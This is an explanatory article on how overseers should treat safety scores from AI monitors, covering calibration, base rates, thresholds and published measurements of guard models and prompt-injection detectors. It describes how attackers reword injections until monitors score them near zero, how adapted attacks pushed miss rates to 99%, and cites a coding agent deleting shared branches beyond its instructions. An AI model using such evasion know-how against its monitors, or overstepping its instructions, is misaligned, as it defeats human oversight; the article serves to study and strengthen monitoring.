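# How overseers should act on safety scores from overconfident monitors

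## Safety scores, thresholds and overconfidence

Companies that let AI systems answer the public, write software or run commands usually check them with a monitor. A monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's input, output or proposed action and gives it a safety score, which is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that it is harmful. An overseer, either a person or an automated rule, then acts on the score. Researchers and vendors also call monitors guard models, guardrails, safety classifiers or detectors.

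An overseer can rely on the size of a safety score only if it matches how often cases with that score turn out to be harmful. Letting cases scored 0.02 through unread may be reasonable if 2% of them are harmful, but it is dangerous if 30% are, and the overseer can't tell the difference from the score alone. Many monitors are overconfident, meaning that they report scores closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify. Overconfidence tends to grow when attackers change their methods.

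### One command through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion would be hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent.

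Before the command runs, the monitor gives it a score, say 0.83, and the overseer compares that score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the overseer either blocks the command or escalates it to a human reviewer. If the command had scored 0.31, it would have run. An overseer can also use two thresholds, for instance blocking everything above 0.9 and escalating everything between 0.3 and 0.9.

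When the monitor is a language model, the score comes out of the model's choice of its next word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual derivation. The instructions ask for a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", the model gives each of those words a raw value z, and a normalising step turns the two values into probabilities that add up to 1:

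score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

Only the gap between the two values matters. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 7 gives 0.999, so modest differences push the score to one end of the scale. This step doesn't check the score against how often such cases are harmful. Training can also make scores more extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident about them. Several of the guard models that Liu and colleagues examined gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

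Claude Code's monitor doesn't use a numeric score. A fast stage answers yes or no, and a slower stage reasons through whatever the fast stage flags. Anthropic sets the threshold through the wording of the fast stage's instructions, which tell it to err on the side of blocking. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. This setup is now the default for subscribers on four of Anthropic's plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

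Some monitors review actions only after they happen. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand described OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents this way, with faster checks before an action as a later possibility. An overseer using such a monitor can investigate and repair damage, but cannot prevent a command from running.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

A miss is a harmful case that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless case that scores at or above it. The number of each depends on the monitor and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

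Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. It flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. More than 99 flags in every 100 are false alarms, although the monitor is wrong about only 1% of harmless actions. With b for the base rate, d for the share of harmful cases the monitor catches and f for the share of harmless cases it flags, the general formula is:

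positive predictive value = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the term with f is much larger than the rest. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson assumed 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the catch rate from 100% to 70% lowered that share only to about 58%, so the share of real alarms depended far more on false alarms than on misses.

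In Claude Code, a current system, Anthropic measured false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real commands and misses on 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The miss rate is rough because it rests on only 52 cases. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful (an assumption, not Anthropic's figure), those rates would produce 83 true flags and about 4,000 false alarms per million actions, a positive predictive value of 2%. A false alarm does little harm in that product because the agent usually tries another way. It is a much bigger burden where a person has to read every flag. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) puts an analyst's pace at twelve alerts an hour, and at that pace the 10,089 flags in the table would take about 840 hours to read.

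Test results can hide all this. Erbacher notes that research data sets often contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does, and cites one in which attacks make up 40%. On that set, the monitor from the table would have a positive predictive value of 98.4%. Erbacher also found that published papers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities, including the share of harmless cases that get flagged and the share of flags that are harmless. For the monitor in the table, the first is 1% and the second is 99.1%.

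The unflagged cases are almost all harmless, and this too is mostly an effect of the base rate. Only 10 of the 989,911 are harmful, about 1 in 99,000. But the unflagged cases would still be 99.99% harmless with a very poor monitor that caught 10 harmful actions instead of 90. Axelsson also noted that at a low base rate, "no alarm" is nearly always right, whatever the detector can do. An overseer therefore learns very little about a monitor from seeing that unflagged actions rarely cause harm.

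### Calibration and discrimination

A monitor is calibrated when its scores match the observed frequency of harm. For example, 20% of the cases it scores 0.2 are harmful. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

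The monitor below, with invented scores, ranks perfectly and is badly calibrated.

| Proposed command | Safety score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in the project folder | 0.001 | No |
| Run the project's tests | 0.002 | No |
| Install a package the project already declares | 0.004 | No |
| Post a private script to a public site | 0.03 | Yes |
| Retry a deployment with its safety check switched off | 0.05 | Yes |
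| Delete shared branches the user did not name | 0.08 | Yes |

Every harmful command scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.028 even though half the commands are harmful, and a threshold of 0.5 misses all three harmful ones. A threshold of 0.02 would sort all six correctly. An overseer who only compares scores with a threshold doesn't need good calibration, as long as someone has fitted the threshold to this monitor's scores on similar cases. Bad calibration causes problems when someone reads the score as a probability, derives the threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, or keeps the same threshold after the data change.

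A monitor can also be well calibrated without ranking actions usefully. In the example of a million actions, a monitor that gave every action a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish between them. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the similar example of a spam filter that scores every email 0.6 when 60% of emails are spam. Roitman also describes temperature scaling, a common way to repair calibration by dividing the raw values by a constant. This makes all the scores more extreme or less extreme without changing their order, so two monitors can have identical rankings and very different calibration.

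Real monitors can rank examples better than their rivals while giving less reliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on public safety benchmarks. Qwen3Guard ranked examples best, scoring 94.06 out of 100 on a measure related to AUROC, but its probabilities were clearly less reliable than those of the team's own LLaDA-Guard, which scored slightly lower at 92.66.

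### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the cases into groups with similar scores, take the gap between average score and share harmful in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |s_g − h_g|

Here n_g is the number of cases in group g, N the number of all cases, s_g the group's average score and h_g the share of the group that is harmful. A thousand cases in three groups might look like this:

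| Group | Cases | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| Middle | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| High | 100 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.027 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.061, so the scores are off by about 6 percentage points on average. Although this error seems small, the low group contains more than a quarter of the harmful cases (40 of 150), with scores around 0.02. These confident misses, harmful cases that the monitor scores close to 0, barely affect the ECE because the group also contains 760 harmless cases.

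*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of monitors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads), proves this. If a monitor confidently misses m attacks among N cases, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE. In the example of a million actions, ten confident misses could add no more than 0.00001. The rarer the attacks, the less missing them can raise the ECE. Biswas therefore also calculates the error on attacks alone, and severity, which is the average of 1 minus the score over the missed attacks. A severity near 1 means that the missed attacks scored far below the threshold.

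Comparing published ECE figures can also mislead, because ECE can be calculated from the probability of harm or from confidence in the predicted class. Guo and colleagues use confidence in the predicted class, and Liu and colleagues follow them. Under this definition, a score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe" and is grouped with a score of 0.95, so errors at the two ends can cancel. Suppose half the cases score 0.05 and 15% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.95 and all of them are harmful. The ECE is 0.075 when calculated from the probability of harm, but 0.025 when calculated from confidence in the predicted class.

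### Scores too near 0 and scores too near 1

An overconfident monitor can give a harmful input a very low score and let it through. Biswas says a low score is usually read as evidence that the input is safe. A confident miss is therefore worse than a narrow one, because the application treats the input as safer. An overseer who escalates only doubtful scores, such as those between 0.3 and 0.9, will never send a confident miss to a reviewer. The miss also leaves no record, so someone has to find it by other means. For example, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with incidents that employees had reported separately, and that the monitor had flagged every one. That comparison would not reveal harm that neither the monitor nor an employee noticed.

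When an overconfident monitor wrongly flags harmless work, it can give that work a score near the top of the scale, so the false alarm looks certain. A rule that blocks everything above 0.9 will then stop the work without anyone reviewing it. A human overseer who sees a score of 0.97 is less likely to take a second look at the evidence, and after many such scores on harmless cases may discount alarms altogether. Someone usually notices a false alarm, though, because users can complain when their requests fail.

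For an overseer, "overconfident" is the better word for a monitor that gives a score of 0.05 to cases that are harmful 40% of the time, because that score implies far too much certainty that the cases are harmless. Roitman calls such a score "underconfident" because it is too low, as would some other authors.

A monitor that has learned to react to alarming words can make both errors, being too sure that harmless text is harmful and that harmful text is safe. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guard models a few words at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. WildGuard, one of the stronger models in their comparison, correctly passed only 77% of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, including a question about killing a mosquito. Biswas found the opposite error in prompt-injection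 monitors, which responded to harmful wording rather than to the structure of an injection, so a hijacking instruction in bland language could score near 0.

### Three changes that spoil calibration

Attacks can become more common while harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. Statisticians call this prior probability shift or label shift. The monitor's ranking of cases and its rates of misses and false alarms at a given threshold stay the same, but its probabilities are no longer calibrated. Suppose a monitor is calibrated at a base rate of 1%, and the base rate rises to 10%. The odds of harm at every score go up elevenfold, so cases scored 0.2 are now harmful 73% of the time. If attacks become rarer instead, the scores overstate the risk. When a monitor calibrated on test data with 40% attacks is deployed where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1.5% of the cases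 it scores 0.99 will be harmful.

Bayes' theorem corrects this if the overseer knows the new base rate, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that answer only when sufficiently sure. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of an unadjusted policy fell to 0.753. Correcting for the shift by exact reweighting brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then handled only 45.5% of the cases itself.

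Attacks can change form even if their base rate stays the same. Instructions that used to arrive in a user's prompt may now arrive in an email, a web page or code. There is no general formula for recalibrating the monitor, because the relation between what it reads and what is harmful has changed in an unknown way. In the hardest case, the inputs look the same as before and only their consequences differ. *Available Guardrails* found that comparing old and new inputs then gives no signal to correct with. Freshly labelled cases helped after a mild change, but coverage fell by roughly half. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system made no decisions.

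**Attackers respond to the monitor.** In adversarial shift, new cases differ from old ones because someone has selected them for their low scores. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the rewordings of some attack. An attacker who tries 50 rewordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works and can then use it repeatedly. The monitor's record on the original attacks stays at 95%. Biswas's rewriting program worked this way, turning injections into innocuous prose without access to the monitors' internals.

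Tests are easier for a monitor when the attacks in them weren't designed to get past it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters could often block existing jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training), especially those whose designers had not tried to get past a filter. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by allowing an agent under an attacker's control at most twenty refusals in a session before a person steps in. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can practise elsewhere on a copy of the monitor. Once a method works, more attackers may also start using it, which raises the base rate of attacks while the scores on those attacks drop towards 0. The overseer then sees fewer flags, just as they would if attacks had really declined.

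## Measurements of safety classifiers under new attacks

Guard models are poorly calibrated even on ordinary benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested six of them on prompts and nine on AI responses. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 on prompts, from WildGuard, and 0.114 on responses, from MD-Judge. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another, so an overseer who had checked it only on the first set would have trusted it far too much on the second. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2's ECE on answers to jailbreak prompts was 0.058 when Qwen wrote the answers and 0.394 when Zephyr did. A company could therefore worsen its monitor's calibration just by changing the model behind its product.

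On the jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 and an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are right.) Most of this calibration error came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Because Liu and colleagues calculate ECE from confidence in the predicted class, overconfidence can account for at most 0.134 of the 0.349. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. The result is good evidence that jailbreaks disrupt calibration, but not that they make a monitor overconfident.

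### A threshold frozen before the attacks change

Biswas directly examined the scores that three released prompt-injection monitors gave to attacks they missed: ProtectAI-v2, from the company ProtectAI, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The Prompt Guard models are much smaller than guard models such as LLaDA-Guard, which has 8 billion parameters.

For each monitor, Biswas set the threshold so that 1% of 399 harmless prompts would score at or above it. One per cent of 399 is about four prompts, so a handful of unusual prompts decided where each threshold fell. Biswas then froze the thresholds and ran the monitors on other test sets. The paper counts five shifts, but one of them is the original set of direct injections, and another contains no attacks at all. These are the miss rates on the four sets with attacks:

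| Test set | Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (the original set) | 263 | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful content planted in documents | 60 | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Task-hijacking instructions planted in documents | 150 | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 14% | 1% | 8% |

All three monitors missed more than half the attacks in the original set. New attacks didn't always raise the miss rate. The monitors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble their training data, and the larger Prompt Guard missed a smaller share of attacks with harmful content than of direct injections. It missed about 22% of the attacks with harmful content, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 attacks, 13 of which were missed (95% interval 12% to 33%). Task hijacking, where a planted instruction overrides the AI system's assigned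 task without adding harmful content, was hard for every monitor to detect.

Biswas tested whether an overseer could detect a dangerous shift by measuring how unfamiliar the new inputs look. Biswas trained a separate classifier to tell the original attacks from each new set. It separated all three new sets almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks that the monitors handled well, so unfamiliarity did not indicate which attacks the monitors would miss.

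The misses had more than one cause. On the hijacking attacks, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, and resetting the threshold on harmless documents didn't help. Biswas also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a fourth monitor. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on the same attacks but still missed 80.5% of them, because the frozen threshold was wrong for its scores. An overseer who saw only the flags couldn't tell whether a monitor was failing to score attacks above harmless documents or just needed a new threshold.

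To find out whether the missed attacks were dangerous, Biswas ran the planted attacks against two small open models that had no other defence. About 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. Missed attacks worked roughly as often as caught ones, so the monitors weren't missing only weak attacks. Of the attacks that worked, ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard had missed between 53% and 68%, and the smaller Prompt Guard had missed nearly all.

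Those attacks came from public collections and weren't designed to beat these particular monitors. In a further test with 91 attacks adapted to each monitor, the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI-v2's rose from 65% to 87%. Adapting the attacks also made them less effective against the smaller target model, where the share that worked fell from 39% to between 15% and 20%. This test is the study's only measurement of adversarial shift.

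Frozen thresholds failed on harmless inputs too. ProtectAI-v2's false-alarm rate rose from 1% on the original prompts to 40% on harmless documents and 46% on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in monitors that read a language model's internal signals instead of its text. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated prompts, then measured false alarms on prompts from real users. For one monitor, MTK, the rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it monitored.

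A monitor's failure at a threshold doesn't prove that it is badly calibrated, though. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes monitors that ranked cases well but whose performance collapsed at strict thresholds. The paper suggests miscalibration as the cause, but its experiments didn't measure calibration.

### How an ECE of 0.062 can hide the attacks

The larger Prompt Guard had an ECE of 0.062, calculated over harmless documents and planted attacks with harmful content together, which many people would call good calibration. Biswas found an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. This error measures how far each attack's score falls below 1, so the attacks scored 0.093 on average.

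The two numbers are compatible because the set had only 60 attacks among 838 cases, or 7.2%. Multiplying 0.072 by 0.907 gives 0.065, which is close to the pooled ECE. Nearly all of the pooled error comes from the attacks, but the pooled figure is small because most of the cases are harmless documents.

It helps to compare this with a monitor that gives every case a score of 0 and never catches anything. All its cases fall into one group with an average score of 0, so its ECE equals the share of attacks, here 0.072. Prompt Guard's 0.062 is only slightly better. The same comparison works for the other test sets:

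| Test set for Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Share of attacks, and ECE of a monitor that always scores 0 | Pooled ECE | Error on attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.499 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Direct injections | 0.397 | 0.302 | 0.766 |
| Planted harmful content | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| Planted task hijacking | 0.162 | 0.159 | 0.997 |

On jailbreaks, the monitor performs far better than one that always scores 0, but on task hijacking the two perform practically the same. The monitor's ECE on task hijacking nevertheless doesn't look disastrous. It is 0.159, about half the ECE on direct injections.

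In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested the same monitor on 47,611 cases, 88% of which were attacks, and got an ECE of 0.821. Published ECEs for this monitor therefore range from 0.028 to 0.821. The test sets differ in their share of attacks as well as the types of attack, and an ECE reported without that share means very little.

Biswas's three-step proof gives the limit on how much confident misses can add to the ECE. Suppose a monitor misses m attacks among N cases and gives each missed attack a score of at most e, a number close to 0.

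1. Every missed attack contributes at least 1 − e to the average that makes up severity, so the severity is at least 1 − e.
2. Suppose k of the missed attacks fall into a score group with n_g cases. They raise the share of harmful cases in that group by at most k / n_g. The group has a weight of n_g / N in the ECE, so the most they can add is (n_g / N) × (k / n_g) = k / N. Adding this up over all the groups gives at most m / N.
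3. Now add more harmless cases, all correctly scored near 0. N grows while m stays the same, so m / N shrinks towards 0. The severity doesn't change, because harmless cases don't enter into it.

For example, the larger Prompt Guard missed 13 of the attacks with harmful content, and the severity of those misses was 0.998. The misses can add at most 13/838, or 0.016, to the ECE. If the test included another 100,000 harmless documents, the misses could add at most 0.00013, but their severity would still be 0.998.

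The 13 misses therefore explain only a small part of the 0.062. Most of it comes from the 47 attacks that the monitor caught, whose scores averaged only about 0.12. The monitor flagged them because its threshold was 0.004. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have missed at least 49 of the 60 attacks, because the scores of all 60 add up to less than 6.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that a monitor with confident misses is badly calibrated. The perfectly calibrated but useless monitor that scores every action 0.0001 has a severity of 0.9999 and a calibration error of 0.9999 on attacks alone. Biswas's attack-only calibration error therefore mostly measures whether the monitor can recognise attacks, which is a different property from calibration. That ability is worth knowing about, and the ECE doesn't reveal it.

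### How much of the severity result is built in

Biswas's main finding is that severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 while miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. Biswas concludes that when these monitors miss, they are nearly certain of their wrong answer.

Much of this follows from the definitions. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so severity is at least 1 − t, which is close to 1 because the thresholds in this study were very low. The table compares the measured severity with this minimum and with the value it would have if the missed attacks' scores were spread evenly between 0 and t.

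| Monitor | Threshold | Lowest possible severity | Severity with evenly spread scores | Measured severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.993 to 0.999 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.990 to 0.996 |

The lowest possible value for the larger Prompt Guard was 0.996. It got 0.998 on both sets of planted attacks, which is what it would get if the scores of missed attacks were spread evenly between 0 and its threshold. Only ProtectAI-v2's scores clearly cluster near 0 on every set. Biswas acknowledges the minimum and replies that missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, by a factor of two to thirty, but an even spread would also produce a factor of two.

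Eleven combinations of monitor and test set have a severity figure, and their miss rates run from 0.08 to 0.97, a slightly narrower range than for all combinations. The miss rate of 0.01 has no severity figure because Biswas required at least ten misses and the larger Prompt Guard missed only four jailbreaks.

One of Biswas's early trials counted many harmless requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, as attacks, and the severity still came out near 0.99. Biswas threw that version out and kept only genuine injections. The trial shows that a severity of 0.99 isn't enough on its own to establish that something dangerous happened, since a monitor can also get it when it rightly passes a harmless request.

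Part of the finding still holds. Every missed attack scored below 0.03, so anyone who read the score as a probability would have thought the attack at least 97% likely to be safe. With its threshold set at 0.004 to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the larger Prompt Guard still missed about half of the direct injections.

A higher threshold gives a fairer test of severity. Lan and colleagues report results at a threshold of 0.5, where severity could be as low as 0.5. Besides the two Prompt Guards, they tested Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they asked to state the probability of an attack.

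| Monitor | Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Average score of missed attacks | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 93% | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 91% | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| Jev | 65% | 0.163 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 0.059 | 0.941 |

These numbers largely support Biswas on Prompt Guard. Its missed attacks scored near 0.01 on average, though they could have scored higher and still been missed. Severity varied between the other two monitors and didn't simply follow the miss rate. GPT-5.5 missed far fewer attacks than Jev but was more confident that the ones it missed were safe. An overseer who relied on GPT-5.5 would have to treat a score of about 0.06 as a possible attack.

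The evidence is less independent than the size of the test suggests, because about 86% of the attacks that Lan and colleagues used come from BIPIA, the collection from which Biswas took the planted attacks. Biswas had removed several BIPIA categories because they were ordinary requests that a monitor may be right to pass. If the larger test includes them, some of its confident misses aren't errors. Lan and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, but with tens of thousands of attacks, chance affects the results less than the choice of attacks does.

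### Monitors built to give better probabilities

Three projects from 2026 tried to produce more trustworthy probabilities. Each reports an ECE, but the three figures describe different things.

**LLaDA-Guard.** Instead of predicting a one-word verdict, LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, hides some of the words in a text and estimates how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. If L is the logarithm of the estimated probability of the text under each assumption, then:

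score = 1 / (1 + e^−(L(unsafe) − L(safe)))

LLaDA-Guard is designed to account for the whole text, so one alarming phrase should have less influence. It had the lowest average ECE over seven held-out test sets, at 0.0875, compared with 0.095 for Llama Guard 3, 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 was small, and Llama Guard 3 did much better on one set of moderation examples (0.071 against 0.160).

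The formula also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so its scores overstate the risk wherever harm is rare.

Lek and colleagues also report the overconfident error rate, which counts the errors that matter most to an overseer. It is the share of all test cases that a monitor gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, either harmful cases scored below 0.1 or harmless cases scored above 0.9. In their chart, LLaDA-Guard is among the monitors with a low rate, and Qwen3Guard's rate is substantially higher. The measure is easier to interpret than severity because its cut-off doesn't move with the threshold. However, it mixes confident misses with confident false alarms. It is also a share of all cases, so rare attacks barely affect it or the ECE.

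Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a monitor gave to the right answer, so confident errors raise it sharply. A harmful case has a log loss of 0.9 if the monitor scores it 0.4, and 4.6 if the monitor scores it 0.01. In their results, Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's NemoGuard had nearly the same ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but average log losses of 1.69 and 0.50. An overseer choosing between them by ECE would have seen almost no difference, although Llama Guard 4's errors were much more extreme.

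The tests were in English and included some jailbreaks, but no attacks adapted to LLaDA-Guard. The team warns that its results don't guarantee robustness to such attacks.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) leaves the monitor unchanged and trains a second model to estimate whether each of the monitor's decisions is right. The second model is given only the input and the decision. The Microsoft researchers had in mind companies that can't read their customers' data and so can't check the decisions by hand.

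The study used 13 public data sets covering harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract information. Each set was used for testing after training on the other twelve. This is a harder test than holding back some cases from a data set used in training. The three guard models checked in the study classified only 58% to 69% of cases correctly and missed 46% to 59% of the harmful ones.

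The best ECE for the second model's estimates was 0.206, so its stated confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against reading the estimates as real accuracy rates. Assuming that every decision was correct gave a worse ECE, 0.307 for the most accurate of the three guard models. The estimates were more useful for ranking right decisions above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the best version.

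The 0.206 figure can't be compared with LLaDA-Guard's 0.0875 to determine which monitor is better calibrated, because it describes the probability that a decision is right, not the probability of harm. It also excludes the experiment's most accurate method, which used GPT-5.4, because that model returned a verdict without a probability. The experiment used an unseen data set, but nobody searched for inputs that would fool both the monitor and the model checking it.

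***ProbGuard*** (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to estimate, while an AI system is still writing, the chance that the finished response will be unsafe. The monitor uses the first few steps of the response, including the words the system nearly chose. For training, the system completed each opening 16 times, and the target was the share of completions that were unsafe, so 4 unsafe completions gave a target of 0.25. Ordinary training labels are only 0 or 1, while these targets encourage scores in between.

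The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.007 and 0.099 across nine combinations of AI system and data set. It was lower than that of all 13 competing methods in eight of the nine. In the ninth, ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.094 compared with 0.099.

These are the lowest figures of the three projects, and they come from the easiest conditions. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same three collections as the training prompts. The team trained its own judge model to decide which completions were unsafe, and used it for both training and testing. Unlike most of its competitors, ProbGuard had learned to predict this judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with one collection's own labels 94% of the time, so it was a reasonable source of labels, but the test would count any systematic mistakes it made as correct answers.

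Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard against six kinds of jailbreak. Without a defence, 54% of attacks succeeded on one set of harmful requests and 38% on another. With the largest version of ProbGuard, fewer than 1% succeeded on either set. The team didn't report how many harmless requests the monitor stopped at the same threshold, and a monitor that blocked every request would also stop every attack. They also didn't report calibration under these attacks. The low ECE comes from a separate experiment, and neither experiment shows that the probabilities stay accurate under attack.

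### Monitors that AI companies run

None of these studies measured the calibration of a large monitor that an AI company uses on its own systems. Limited access is one obstacle. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues note that commercial monitors often return only a decision, and used open models instead.

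The closest available evidence is Lan and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5, which suggests that a large model can miss far fewer attacks than a small classifier and still give very low scores to the ones it misses. But Lan and colleagues wrote the model's instructions themselves, and a company's monitor may have different instructions, extra training and more information about the user. Anthropic's published error rates for Claude Code don't show how confident the monitor was when it was wrong, because it outputs only yes or no.

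## Theory of setting a threshold on unreliable scores

An overseer who knows the true probability of harm can work out the best threshold from two costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that a case is harmful. Allowing the case costs p·M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)·F. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)·F is less than p·M, which rearranges to:

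block when p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad (F = 1 and M = 99), the threshold is 0.01, so the overseer should block even a command that is 98% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio of M to F matters, so the overseer has to judge how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss.

The ratio can differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 0.15, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 0.04. Similarly, an overseer of a coding agent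 should use a lower threshold for deleting shared files than for listing them.

The rule works only if p is the true probability. Suppose the monitor scores a case 0.001, but 5% of such cases are harmful. With a threshold of 0.01, the overseer allows the case, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. Blocking it would have had an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the same error would not change the decision, because 0.001 and 0.05 are both below the threshold. Overconfidence near 0 therefore does the most damage when misses cause the largest losses, because the threshold is then close to 0.

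If the scores are too extreme but rank cases well, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by trying different values on labelled cases instead of using the formula. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool that searches for the threshold with the lowest total cost. But the labelled cases must resemble future ones and include enough harmful examples.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate

An overseer can set a threshold without probabilities by choosing what percentage of harmless cases may raise a false alarm. For 1%, the overseer scores 10,000 harmless cases and sets the threshold so that 100 of them score at or above it. About 1% of future harmless cases will then raise a false alarm, provided they resemble the 10,000. This method works whether or not the scores are calibrated, and it needs no examples of attacks.

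This calculation uses no harmful cases, so it doesn't limit the miss rate. The monitors Biswas tested had thresholds set this way, and their miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

A threshold set by a fixed false-alarm rate also stays where it is when attacks become more common. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate b, the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F affect the best decision only through the ratio b·M / ((1 − b)·F). If attacks are rare and become ten times as common, the overseer should therefore lower the threshold about as much as if each miss had become ten times as costly.

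### Correcting scores with labels or a known base rate

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T, chosen so that the scaled scores best fit a set of labelled cases. A T of about 2.35 turns a score of 0.001 into 0.05, which would repair the example above. It also turns 0.999 into 0.95 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

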